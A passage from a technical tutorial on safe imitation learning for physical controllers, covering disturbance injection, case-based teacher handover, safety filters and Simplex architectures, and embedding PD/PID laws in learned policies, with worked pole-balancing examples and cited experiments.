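Random pushes mostly cancel each other out. A constant push of 1.5 rad/s² in one direction does not, so although it is smaller than the typical random push above, it moves an upright pole to 8.6° and holds it there. This reaches the states where demonstrations are needed while keeping the pole in the safe region.

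*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. It computes a value V*(x) for every state x, which measures how close the machine will come to a failure, such as a collision, under the best possible control and the worst disturbance. The slope of V* gives the push that lowers this value fastest. While the teacher demonstrates, the program adds that push to the teacher's command but records the command the teacher intended. At each step it draws the strength of the push at random, up to a chosen maximum, because constant full-strength pushes could bring the machine too close to failure.

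The first test of the method used a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The teacher was an MPC, and computing V* on a grid of about a million states took 17 seconds. The maximum push was a fraction of the robot's largest steering command. As this fraction rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.6, the clone's collision rate fell from 19% to 11% and then 7%. The cost of its collision-free runs rose by about 6%, since fewer of the demonstrations showed efficient driving. Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART did not improve safety on this task. DART had improved reward and task success in its own tests, so a method can improve a clone's task performance without reducing its collisions.

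In the second test, the teacher was a PID controller that steered a simulated aircraft along a runway using the aircraft's true position and heading, but the clone had to steer from camera images. The clone left the runway in 66% of runs with a maximum push of 0.1 of the steering limit, 63% with 0.3, and 11% with 0.5. An engineer who had stopped at 0.3 might have concluded that the method did not work. The clone again lost some accuracy, as the mean squared distance from the centreline in the safe runs rose from 9.5 to 14.1.

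The third test used a small physical quadrotor flown by a person. Ordinary clones collided in 11 of 20 flights through four arrangements of obstacles, two of which did not appear in training. The SAFE-GIL clones did not collide in any of their 20 flights. The improvement is clear, but 20 flights without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

SAFE-GIL needs a model of the machine, an explicit definition of failure, and a teacher that can recover from the pushes. Ciftci and colleagues warn that a teacher may fail if the pushes are too strong, and they found the best balance between safety and performance with pushes at 20–30% of the control range. With a PD law, the user can calculate a safe limit beforehand, because the controller can tolerate pushes as large as the imitation errors it can tolerate. On the pole, pushes of up to 1.04 rad/s² cannot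 take the state out of the ellipse, but they can tilt an upright pole to about 6°, much further than safe random noise usually does.

### Handing unfamiliar states to the teacher

DAgger lets the clone act and make its own mistakes, while noise injection keeps the teacher in control. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) combines the two in a method called PI-SRL. The clone acts wherever it has data, and the teacher takes over everywhere else. The method first copies the teacher, then improves on the copy.

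The clone is a memory of cases instead of a neural network. Each case holds a state and the action the teacher took there. When the machine reaches a state, the program looks for the nearest stored state. If the distance between the two is below a fixed limit, the current state counts as *known*, and the program repeats the stored action. Otherwise the current state is *unknown*, so the teacher chooses the action, and the program stores the state and action as a new case. If the memory exceeds its maximum size, the program deletes the cases it has used least.

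At first the memory is empty and the teacher chooses every action. On a pole-balancing task, almost every action came from the stored cases after 45 to 50 episodes, and the pole never fell during this step. García and Fernández set the distance limit to the average distance between consecutive states in a run of the teacher.

They compared this selective clone with one that stored every state and action from the teacher's own runs and always repeated the nearest stored action. The pole-balancing task was a version of CartPole with a continuous force and episodes of 10,000 steps. An episode ended in failure if the pole passed 12° or the cart left its track. In the helicopter task, the program had to hold a simulated helicopter in place in wind for 6,000 steps. In a business simulator, it ran a company for 52 rounds and failed if the company went bankrupt. The average reward per episode, or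 profit for the business, was as follows:

| Task | Teacher | Selective clone | Store-everything clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 9,292 | 9,230 | 8,055, failing in most episodes |
| Helicopter | −78,036 | −85,130, no crashes | Much lower, with repeated crashes |
| Business | €5.24 million | €4.02 million | €3.98 million |

In an informal trial on the helicopter task, García and Fernández stored 600,000 cases from 100 episodes of the teacher, and the resulting clone crashed continually. The selective clone held at most 49,735 cases and did not crash. They attribute the crashes to compounding error. Every stored action is slightly wrong for the state in which the program uses it, and the helicopter drifts into states unlike any in memory. Recording more of the teacher's flights mainly adds cases similar to those already stored. In the selective method, the clone's own errors take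 it into states the memory doesn't cover, and the teacher supplies the missing cases.

Storing everything was enough to produce a safe clone in the business task, and it also worked well in a fourth task, parking a car. The business task has only 52 decisions over which errors can build up, compared with 6,000 for the helicopter, which may explain the difference. Ordinary recordings may be enough when the task is short and the system tolerates errors.

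### Exploring from the stored cases

The second step of PI-SRL is meant to improve on the teacher's performance. The program first estimates the value of each stored state, which is the total future reward that usually follows that state. Then it runs new episodes. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the machine is back in a known one.

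After each episode, the program checks whether the total reward was within 5% of the best so far or better. If not, it discards the episode. If so, it looks at each known state s in which it took a noisy action, received a reward r and reached a next state s', and computes

δ = r + γ·V(s') − V(s)

Here V is the estimated value and γ discounts later rewards. A positive δ means the noisy action turned out better than expected, so the program stores it in place of the old one. It also stores the teacher's actions from the unknown states. Over many episodes, the set of known states moves towards better behaviour. In the parking task, the car first took the long way around an obstacle, as its teacher did, and later found a shorter route on the other side.

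The noise level σ sets the balance between improvement and accidents. In all four tasks, the setting that earned PI-SRL its highest reward also caused failures:

- In the parking task, σ = 0.0009 caused no collisions but improved little on the teacher. With σ = 0.09, the reward was highest, but the car hit something in about 79 of 500 episodes. With σ = 0.9, there were more collisions and the reward fell.
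- In pole balancing, the best setting was σ = 0.00009. It led to 126 failures in the first 4,000 episodes and 117 in the next 8,000, as the known states gradually moved closer to upright and away from the limits.
- The helicopter did not crash with σ = 0.0009 or less. With σ = 0.009 it crashed occasionally, but its performance was near-optimal.
- The business avoided bankruptcy with σ = 9 and earned the most with σ = 90, at the price of a few bankruptcies.

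The units of σ differ between tasks, so an engineer cannot reuse a good value from one task in another. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a physical machine the engineer would have to cause accidents to find the limit.

García and Fernández describe PI-SRL as completely safe if the engineer runs only the first step, but in one of their experiments this safety did not extend to disturbances larger than those the clone was built and tested with. They built the parking clone with random steering disturbances of standard deviation 0.1, and it did not collide even with a little exploration. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.3, the same clone collided repeatedly, even though they had set σ to zero so that the program added no exploration of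 its own.

They also started the second step from worse helicopter clones, using the highest of the useful noise levels. A clone that crashed occasionally still led to a near-optimal policy, but with more crashes during learning than a clone that had never crashed. A clone that crashed in nearly every episode improved somewhat, then got stuck at poor performance. With both of the clones that crashed, most crashes came early in learning. A near-optimal clone kept its performance and improved slightly. So the quality of the first clone affected the number of crashes more consistently than it affected the final performance.

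### A cloned controller for a nuclear plant

Well-chosen data can still leave a substantial failure rate. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) cloned an MPC for a simulated pressurised-water reactor whose output has to follow changing electricity demand. The controller adds or dilutes boron in the coolant, and it must keep the axial offset, a measure of the power imbalance between the top and bottom of the core, within a strict limit at all times.

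The initial data were about 80,000 state-action pairs from 260 simulated runs of the MPC, each covering 48 hours of plant operation. DAgger then added 100 runs for each clone. Every clone was tested on 1,000 further 48-hour runs. The clones differed in the size and structure of their networks. Two used a single encoder for all the inputs. The other two encoded slow variables, fast variables and outside inputs separately, and one of these had an extra training term that discouraged its internal features from duplicating each other.

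| Controller | Average difference from the MPC's actions | Runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single encoder, size 64 | 0.80% | 5.9% |
| Single encoder, size 128 | 0.98% | 7.8% |
| Separate encoders | 0.78% | 2.2% |
| Separate encoders, extra term | 0.68% | 4.7% |
| MPC | 0 | 0% |

The clone with the smallest imitation error broke the limit more than twice as often as the clone with the next smallest. Imitation error is an average that counts an error in the middle of the permitted range the same as an equal error at its edge, although only the error at the edge is likely to break the limit. Beja-Battais and colleagues conclude that the clones cannot safely replace the MPC on their own, and recommend using a clone's output as a first guess for the MPC's optimiser. Used this way, three of the four clones produced no violations in 1,000 runs and the fourth produced four, while computing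 time fell by about 15%.

The MPC never broke the limit in these tests, so its demonstrations were all safe, but a policy cloned from safe demonstrations can still be unsafe. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) also point this out in *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, and their method switches to a recovery policy at run time. DAgger had even supplied the MPC's actions in states that the clones reached themselves. This reduces the average error in those states, but a run still breaks the limit if the error is too large at one critical moment.

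More rounds of data collection might have lowered the violation rates further, and an engineer can measure any improvement by testing each new clone. If a clone completed 1,000 independent runs without a violation, the engineer could be 95% confident that its true violation rate was below 0.3%. That bound would hold only for the demand patterns and plant conditions in the test. The parking clone, for example, had no violations until its steering became less precise.

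A proof of safety from the controller's margin needs a single bound on the policy's error that holds in every state, and no collection of demonstrations can include every state. On the pole, a network could match the PD law at all 950 grid points and still be wrong between them. With points 1° and 1°/s apart, the PD law's command changes by up to 0.47 rad/s² between opposite corners of a grid square. A network's command could change by any amount over the same distance unless the engineer can limit how sharply it varies.

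## Checking the learned policy's actions while it runs

A *safety filter* is a program that checks each action the clone proposes before the motor receives it, and substitutes a trusted action if the check fails. It only has to check the action for the machine's current state, so it can work even if an engineer can never show that the clone is accurate at every state. If the filter is sound, the machine stays in the safe region even when the clone is badly wrong, so nobody has to bound the imitation error.

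### Handing the pole back to the PD law

For the pole, the simplest filter switches between the clone and the PD law. The clone can control the pole as long as the PD law takes over before the state leaves the ellipse V ≤ 0.0272, inside which the PD law keeps the pole within 9°. A program that checks the state 50 times a second has to switch at a value of V below 0.0272, because the pole keeps moving between checks.

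Suppose the motor can deliver at most 5 rad/s², slightly more than the 4.8 rad/s² that the PD law can command in the ellipse. For any command u, in radians and seconds,

V' = θ² + 3.84θθ' + 0.1θ'² + (0.1θ + 0.157θ')·u

The largest value of V' in the ellipse is 0.574 per second. It occurs when the pole is at about 3.6° and moving outward at 29°/s while the motor pushes outward at full strength. In 0.02 seconds V can therefore rise by at most 0.0115, which gives an inner threshold of

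0.0272 − 0.0115 = 0.0157

If V is at most 0.0157 at one check, the state will still be in the ellipse at the next check, whatever the clone commands. If V is higher, the PD law acts instead. Holding each PD command for 0.02 seconds adds an error, but the error is too small to push the state out of the ellipse.

The inner set includes the pole at rest at angles up to 6.7°. With 500 checks a second, the threshold rises to 0.0261, and the clone can keep control up to 8.7°. A stronger motor lowers the threshold. At 20 rad/s² and 50 checks a second, the same calculation shows that V could rise by up to 0.038 in one step, which is more than it rises from the center of the ellipse to its edge. The engineer would then have to clip the clone's commands or check more often.

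The clone u = −6θ, which dropped the pole when it ran without the filter, is harmless with it. After a slight draught, the pole drifts outward until V passes 0.0157, at about 5.6°. The PD law then takes over, and the pole turns back at about 6.5°. Exploration noise is also harmless, because the calculation already allows for the worst command the motor can deliver.

Control engineers call this arrangement a *Simplex architecture*. It combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a trusted simple one, and a monitor that switches between them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. Their safe controller was a linear law like the PD law, with four gains. The other controller was a small network trained in simulation. The monitor computed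 xᵀPx, scaled to equal 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid, and switched to the safe controller when the value reached 1. It returned control to the network only when the value had fallen below 0.1, because a single threshold would make the two controllers alternate rapidly. In one test, the network responded to a strong push by driving the pendulum towards instability, and the safe controller recovered it.

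This monitor had no inner threshold. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor must simulate one step ahead to guarantee safety, since one bad command could make the state unrecoverable before the next check. They left the simulation out because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true set of recoverable states, and they report that the problem never occurred. For the pole, the threshold of 0.0157 prevents this problem without simulation. Predicting the next state would be less cautious, because the clone could then keep control near the edge of the ellipse whenever its command would keep the state inside.

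### Checking a whole plan

An engineer who cloned an MPC because it was too slow cannot fall back on it in the middle of a run. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, use a stored plan as the fallback instead. Their network outputs a sequence of N actions, and at every step the program does the following:

1. It measures the state and obtains a new sequence from the network.
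2. It simulates the sequence on the model. The sequence passes if every predicted state and action is within the limits and the last state lies in a *terminal set*, where a simple terminal controller is known to be safe.
3. If the sequence passes and its cost is no higher than that of the stored sequence, the program adopts it. Otherwise it keeps the stored one.
4. It applies the first action of the adopted sequence. It then stores the remaining actions, with one action of the terminal controller added at the end, for the next step.

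The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the program has a sequence of actions that passes the test. After it applies the first action, the machine is in the state that the model predicted, and the remaining actions still keep it within the limits. Those actions bring the machine into the terminal set, and the added action keeps it there for one more step. The remaining actions and the added one therefore form a new sequence that passes the test. The proof requires a safe sequence at the start and a model that predicts the machine's motion correctly, but it doesn't require the network to be accurate.

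The network's accuracy still affects how often the program uses it. Hose and colleagues trained their networks on a robust MPC that tolerates action errors of up to ε. If the network's error is below ε everywhere, its sequences always pass the safety test, although the program may still reject them if the fallback has a lower cost. If the error is larger in some states, the program falls back more often, but the machine remains safe. In Hertneck and colleagues' approach, by contrast, an error above ε removes the guarantee.

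Hose and colleagues tested the scheme in simulation on a chemical reactor with two state variables and a quadcopter with ten, which had to avoid a wall:

| System | Safe runs, network alone | Safe runs with the check | Steps that used the stored sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 99.9% | 100% | 48.8% |
| Quadcopter | 84.8% | 100% | 8.2% |

The reactor's network was almost always safe, but the check still rejected its sequence about half the time. Of those rejected sequences, 99.9% failed the cost test. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that the network is dangerous. For the quadcopter, 72.5% of the rejected sequences would have broken a limit on the state. The network and the check together took 0.08 ms per step for the reactor and 0.21 ms for the quadcopter, about a ten-thousandth of the time needed to solve the MPC problem.

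*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the cost test so that a new sequence may cost slightly more than the stored one, by at most a fixed fraction of the cost of the step just taken. The total cost still falls from step to step, so the machine still converges to its target. This change raised the share of steps that used the network's sequence from 4.4% to 97.1% on a simulated robot arm, and from 35.7% to 98.3% on a vehicle among obstacles. Across four systems, the learned policies broke a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. A decision took at most 0.46 ms on average, compared with 12 to 35 ms for the MPC.

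They also ran the stored sequence alone, without the network. When the first plan came from the MPC, the control cost was at most 1.6% higher than when running the MPC throughout, and on the robot arm it was slightly lower than with the network. The network helped when the first plan was poor. With a deliberately bad first plan, the stored sequence's control cost was 11% to 71% higher than the MPC's, and adding the network reduced the excess to between 0.1% and 5.3%. Much of a filtered policy's good performance may therefore come from the fallback, so an engineer should test the fallback alone before attributing that performance to the clone.

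A user with a PD law can apply the same scheme, with the PD law as the terminal controller and its ellipse as the terminal set. A plan of one action is then the same as the one-step prediction. A longer plan could pass through states outside the ellipse, provided the angle stayed within 9° and the plan ended inside the ellipse. An unstable machine such as the pole needs feedback while it follows the stored plan, because a list of raw commands would not correct a growing deviation. Hose and colleagues plan corrections to a stabilising feedback law, so the machine still responds to its measured state.

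### Changing the action as little as possible

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most safety filters use binary logic. They pass an action unchanged while a safety margin is large enough, and otherwise they either replace it or project it onto the set of safe actions. A filter that projects solves

minimise |a − a_clone|² over all actions a that satisfy the safety constraint

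Suppose the pole is at 6°, moving outward at 12°/s, and the constraint is the control barrier condition with h = 0.0272 − V and α = 5 per second. The clone, −6θ, commands −36°/s². The smallest change that satisfies the condition gives −71°/s², while switching to the PD law would give −204°/s². Making the smallest change keeps the motion smoother and leaves the clone more influence than switching would.

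But the constraint requires only that the pole stay in the ellipse, not that it return to upright. With this clone, the filter lets the pole drift to the edge and then supplies just enough torque to hold it there, so the pole ends up leaning at about 8.9° indefinitely. This is safe, but the pole is not balanced in any useful sense. The switching filter would have brought it back.

Nurbayeva and Rubagotti (2024), in *Safely Imitating Predictive Control Policies for Real-Time Human-Aware Manipulator Motion Planning*, used a filter of this kind on a UR5 industrial robot arm sharing its workspace with a person. The arm must move more slowly when the person is closer, so that it can stop before contact even if the person approaches at 2 m/s. The clone imitates an MPC and sets the speeds of the six joints every 50 ms. The filter finds the nearest speeds that meet the current limits, without predicting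 future motion. Such speeds always exist, because a stationary arm meets the limits.

The researchers tested the real arm with recorded human movements. The unfiltered clone exceeded the speed limits 33.42% of the time in the first trial, and 40.67% in a second trial with the recorded movements shifted closer to the arm. The filtered clone never exceeded them in either trial. We can't infer from these percentages how often the filter intervened, because the filtered arm moves differently and meets different limits. The filter made the task take longer and raised its cost, although the filtered clone still finished sooner than the MPC in the first trial.

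In *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues simulated an arm whose links bend. Such an arm keeps swinging after its motors stop, so a filter that checks only the present moment may act too late. They used a *predictive safety filter*, which solves a short MPC problem. Its main objective is to keep the first action close to the clone's, and its plan must end with the arm at rest. To reduce computation time, the filter models each flexible link with one bending segment, while the original MPC uses three and the simulated arm has ten. The clone and filter together ran about eight times faster than the MPC but did not get quite as close to the target.

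Mamedov and colleagues' filter greatly reduced safety violations, but it did not prevent all of those by a second policy, which they had trained with reinforcement learning. Their results therefore do not support their description of the safety constraints as guaranteed. The filter can fail because its model is cruder than the simulated arm, and because it treats the limits as soft, with a penalty for exceeding them, so that the optimiser can always return an answer. Mamedov and colleagues do not report how often the filter changed an action, but the reinforcement learning policy lost far more accuracy than the clone, which suggests that the filter changed its actions much more. A clone of a safe controller mostly proposes safe actions, so it is better suited to use with a filter than a policy trained only for reward.

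### A cautious policy as the fallback during learning

Wendl and colleagues apply a run-time check while a policy is still learning. Where PI-SRL called on its teacher in unfamiliar states, their algorithm, SOOPER, calls on a cautious *prior policy* when the predicted cost of continuing is too high. The designer sets a budget d for the expected discounted cost of a run. At step t, the new policy proposes an action a in state s, and the program computes

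Φ = (discounted cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking a now and following the prior policy afterwards. If Φ is below d, the machine takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. The new policy can therefore enter states that the prior would avoid, as long as the prior could still finish the run within the budget.

The estimate comes from a model of the machine that the program learns from its own data. The program trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much their predictions differ. Where the predictions differ, it adds a penalty to the cost, so an unfamiliar action gets a higher cost and the prior policy takes over early. As data accumulate, the predictions differ less and the new policy can choose more of the actions.

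The new policy trains inside this learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends when the prior policy would have taken over, and the new policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover only when it can collect more reward by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to gather useful data.

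Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. They also prove that the average shortfall in reward, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero. Besides assumptions about noise and smoothness, the proof requires the true dynamics to always lie within the learned model's error bars, and the prior policy to meet the budget under every model that fits the initial knowledge. The implementation uses the disagreement between networks, which only approximates such error bars.

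The discounting matters if the designer wants to limit the chance of any violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the cost. A policy that left the safe region at that step in every run would therefore meet a budget of 0.01. Wendl and colleagues list constraints that hold at particular states with high probability as future work.

In simulation, prior policies were trained on altered dynamics, and learning continued on the true dynamics, in five tasks with five random seeds each. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five tasks, and none of the three rival methods did so while earning clearly more reward. SOOPER also met the limit on a version of CartPole where the policy received only camera images, and on a navigation task with a prior policy trained from stored data.

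The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions, learning on the real car roughly doubled the reward, while the measured cost stayed within the limit. This is good evidence that a cautious fallback can protect a real machine during learning. A hand-designed controller could fill the same role, but the theory assumes that the prior policy's actions are somewhat random. A PD law would therefore need added noise, and would have to stay within the cost limit with that noise.

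### What the check needs

All of these filters except the learned ones rely on a model and on a measurement of the full state, and errors in either reduce the protection. Suppose the pole's angle sensor reads 1° too low. When the program computes V = 0.0157, the true value can be as high as 0.0207, and one bad command could then carry the state out of the ellipse before the next check. Lowering the threshold to 0.0113 restores the guarantee but causes more handovers.

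The stored-sequence scheme, in its basic form, makes no allowance for prediction errors, since its proof assumes that the machine arrives exactly where the model predicted. Clement and colleagues say that their guarantee does not extend to noisy measurements. On the robot arm, errors of up to 1 mrad in the joint angles and 1 mrad/s in their speeds cut the MPC's success rate by 49 percentage points. The learned policy, running without its filter, kept its success rate of 91.3% with errors ten times as large. A controller that optimises right up to its limits can evidently be more sensitive to measurement errors than a network that imitates or replaces it.

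A safety filter needs a measurement of the machine's state, which may not be available when the policy steers from a camera. In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) call this an open problem for safety filters. An engineer can add a second set of sensors for the filter, but then the machine no longer runs on a camera alone.

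The fallback must also be ready at every moment. The UR5's fallback is to stop, which is always possible. A quadcopter or a pole cannot stop, so it needs a controller that can rescue it from its current state. An engineer who starts from a PD or PID controller already has a fallback that runs almost instantly. The ellipse must still contain only states from which the fallback can recover, and finding such an ellipse becomes harder as the number of state variables grows. Nesti and colleagues could not prove that theirs met this condition. They sampled its boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the safe controller failed to recover.

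The simple checks are rarely too slow to use. On the Furuta pendulum, evaluating xᵀPx took less than 0.4 microseconds, while sending the state to the network and getting its command back took up to 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available. The monitor also switched to the safe controller if the network's command was late, a kind of failure that no imitation error bound covers.

Filters that solve an optimisation problem are slower. If the machine has to run an optimiser anyway, the engineer can use the optimiser to choose the action directly. Wang and colleagues kept the obstacle constraints in an MPC with a very short horizon and trained a network only to estimate the cost beyond that horizon. On a small embedded computer, the short MPC took 9.6 ms per action for a quadrotor, compared with 2.2 seconds for the full MPC and 0.8 ms for a plain clone. The plain clone was safe in 97% of randomly chosen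 states but in only 50% of those near an obstacle, while the short MPC was safe in all of them.

### When the filter intervenes often

A filter changes which states the machine visits, and the clone may have no training data for some of them. In Nurbayeva and Rubagotti's experiments, several filtered clones failed to reach the goal in some trials. All of these clones had learned only from the MPC's own runs. The researchers think the filter pushed the arm into configurations absent from training, where the clone's output became meaningless. Clones trained with DAgger did not have this problem. A filtered clone therefore still needs good demonstrations, because the filter removes the danger from covariate shift but can increase the shift.

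Cao and Borrelli describe the same effect in general terms, saying that an unsafe policy can trigger corrections so frequent or large that the trajectory drifts far from the intended behaviour. One response is to choose corrections that the policy can handle. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) designed a filter for diffusion policies that keeps the robot's motion consistent with the policy's planned path. In tests with robots working near people, it improved task success by up to 68% over filters that react to each danger separately, such as those based on control barrier functions.

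Another response is to train the policy to work with the filter. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) deals with robot policies that take camera images and spoken or written instructions. It points out that nobody can collect in advance exactly the states a filtered policy will visit, because they depend on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. It recommends more varied demonstrations that lie closer to those states than ordinary ones do. An engineer with a formula for the reference controller can instead run DAgger with the filter switched on, which is easier and also protects the machine in the risky early rounds.

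A reinforcement learning program can treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter alters it if necessary, and the policy receives the resulting reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during training and deployment so that the policy learns strategies that avoid needless overrides. The clone that left the pole leaning at 8.9° could improve in this way if leaning reduced its reward.

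### Filters learned from data

Engineers often cannot compute an invariant set for a machine with many state variables, so they train a network to estimate safety instead. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* has a learned *critic*, which scores how safe an action is, and a learned fallback policy. The filter searches for an action close to the proposed one that the critic scores as safe. If it finds none within a fixed number of steps, it uses the fallback. *FAITH* (2026) trains a critic, a fallback and the filter itself from stored experience.

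The critic in these filters is also a network fitted to data, so it can be accurate on average and still wrong in a rare state, which is the problem the check was meant to remove. If the critic scores an unsafe action as safe, nothing else stops that action. *FAITH* addresses this by keeping old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe states, and by sometimes letting the fallback policy take control during training so that the critic also trains on the states that policy reaches. Both measures widen the critic's training data, as DAgger and noise injection do for a clone.

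A learned filter can still reduce accidents, because an accident now happens only if the clone proposes a bad action in a state where the critic is also wrong. The filter helps less if the two networks fail in the same states. If the engineer trained both on the same recordings of a settled pole, both would lack training data for the same states, and the critic would be least reliable where the clone needed correcting.

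Cao, Joa and Borrelli use a learned critic only during training. One network predicts the next state, another estimates the probability that this state is safe, and training penalizes the clone for actions with a low estimate. In a simulated race with camera images, their policy completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while an ordinary DAgger clone never completed ten in a row. With a slow PID controller as the expert, both methods reached 50 laps, but theirs needed fewer rounds. Because the critic does not run on the finished car, the policy needs no state measurement and spends no time on a check, but it also has no fallback. In repeated trials, the racing policy performed best after about 100 rounds, and the researchers recommend stopping at that peak because further training might not improve it.

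## Keeping the controller inside the policy instead of copying it

A PD law needs two multiplications and one addition per command. A small network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons needs about 1,000 multiplications to imitate it, and its output is still slightly wrong. For the pole, the copy is therefore slower and less accurate than the original, and the engineer has to compensate for its errors with extra margin, better demonstrations or a filter. If the machine can run the PD law, the engineer can avoid this work by making the law part of the policy.

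Training a clone was meant to solve two problems. The controller's formula has only three constants for a learning algorithm to adjust, and it never explores. Both problems can be solved without copying the controller.

### Noise on the controller's own output

To make the PD law explore, the program can add a random number to its command:

a = −20θ − 7θ' + w, where w ~ N(0, σ²)

In any state, the probability density of an action a is then

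exp(−(a + 20θ + 7θ')² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Safe-Support Q-Learning, the method of Lim and colleagues, must sample actions from its behaviour policy and compute their probabilities, and these two formulas are enough for both. If the motor clips large commands, some probability collects at the two limits, and the engineer can calculate that amount exactly. If there are only two actions, the program can apply the ε-greedy rule to the controller's choice.

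The imitation error is now zero, so if the model is right and nothing disturbs the pole, only the noise can push it out of the safe region. Gaussian noise always leaves some risk of this, but noise with a small enough bound leaves none. The PD law keeps the pole in its ellipse for every error up to 1.04 rad/s², and at 500 updates a second, holding each command between updates uses about 0.05 rad/s² of that. Every run therefore stays in the ellipse when the noise is drawn uniformly between −0.9 and 0.9 rad/s². With a clone, the imitation error would also count toward the 1.04 rad/s² limit, leaving less room for noise.

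Such small noise explores very little if it is redrawn 500 times a second, because the draws mostly cancel out and move the pole by only about 0.1°. Holding each draw for half a second moves the pole several degrees and is just as safe, because the limit applies however the error varies over time. The program then has to treat the current draw as part of the state.

### A PID law as a network with three weights

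The integral term gives a PID law memory. In *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026) write the law exactly as a *recurrent network*, a network that carries stored values from one step to the next. They do not claim the representation is new, since control engineers have long used an equivalent form.

Let e_t be the error at step t and Δ the time between steps. The network has two memory cells. One holds the running integral I, and the other holds the previous error. At each step the program updates the integral by

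I_t = I_(t−1) + Δ·e_t

and the output is

u_t = c₀·e_t + c₁·I_(t−1) + c₂·e_(t−1)

The three weights are

c₀ = kP + Δ·kI + kD/Δ

c₁ = kI

c₂ = −kD/Δ

Substituting them gives kP·e_t + kI·I_t + kD·(e_t − e_(t−1))/Δ, which is the PID law with the derivative computed as a difference. The memory update is fixed, and training changes only the three weights. Each set of gains corresponds to exactly one set of weights, so the engineer can always recover the gains from the weights. On eight standard simulated systems, including an inverted pendulum, the network and the PID controller gave the same outputs to within 2 × 10⁻¹³.

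But these weights are hard to train. For the pole's PD law at 50 updates a second, c₀ is 370 and c₂ is −350, so the angle gain of 20 is a small difference between two large numbers. If c₀ is 3% too low, the angle gain drops to 8.9, too low to hold the pole up. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues trained the network without a teacher, by minimising a one-step cost function. On six of the standard systems, gradient descent on the weights needed at least 35,668 iterations to find the best gains, compared with at most 156 when it adjusted the gains directly.

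Controller gains that are best for one step are not always safe over a long run. In a nonlinear example, the controller with the best one-step gains diverged when started from 0.52% of random initial states.

Common recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, can only approximate a PID law. Every hidden value in an LSTM lies between −1 and 1, and the output is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant, so it can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the constant. If the error stays at 1, the PID law's integral term grows by kI·Δ at every step and eventually exceeds any such limit. A wider network or larger weights only delay this.

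The result matters less in practice than it may seem, because motors have limits too, and Félix-Arredondo and colleagues note that an LSTM can learn to integrate over runs up to the length of those it was trained on. An engineer who writes the integral into the policy doesn't have to worry about longer runs.

### Adding a learned correction

A policy that can only adjust three gains may not improve much. A *residual policy* therefore adds a trainable network f to the controller k:

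u = k(x) + f(x)

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) traces the idea to a 1988 method called feedback error learning. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), the program adds exploration noise to the correction and records the correction, not the total command, as the action, so the learning algorithm treats the controller as part of the machine and needs no modification. According to *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), early methods of this kind assume that the controller always gives the same command in the same state, as a PD law does.

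If the engineer sets the weights of the network's last layer to zero, f is zero everywhere and the policy starts out identical to the controller. This replaces behaviour cloning and needs no data or training. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) start this way from a controller with a known Lyapunov function in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*. They argue that a simple controller is easier to certify than the same cautious behaviour inside a deep network.

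Félix-Arredondo and colleagues measured how much a correction can add to a PID controller that someone has already tuned well. They simulated three families of systems and tested on 64 new systems from each. The standard of comparison was the best PID controller they could find, using 650 to 1,300 times as many simulated runs as one training run. The correction came from a recurrent network with eight hidden units, and training adjusted the PID gains along with it. The table shows the change in cost relative to the tuned PID controller:

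| Family | Correction, starting from the tuned PID | Correction, starting from generic gains | Tuned PID trained further, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear oscillator | −3.5% | −3.7% | −1.1% |
| Oscillator with a nonlinear spring | −3.5% | +14.0% | −0.8% |
| System with a saturating input | −1.9% | +3.0% | −1.7% |

In all three families, the method missed its main target, set before the test, of a reduction of at least 5% from generic gains. Starting from the tuned controller gave a small but consistent improvement. For the two oscillators, this improvement seems to come mostly from the correction. For the third family, it came mostly from tuning the PID further, although the researchers added this comparison only after seeing the main results. No run failed under any controller, so the experiment doesn't show which one is safest.

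### Capping the correction

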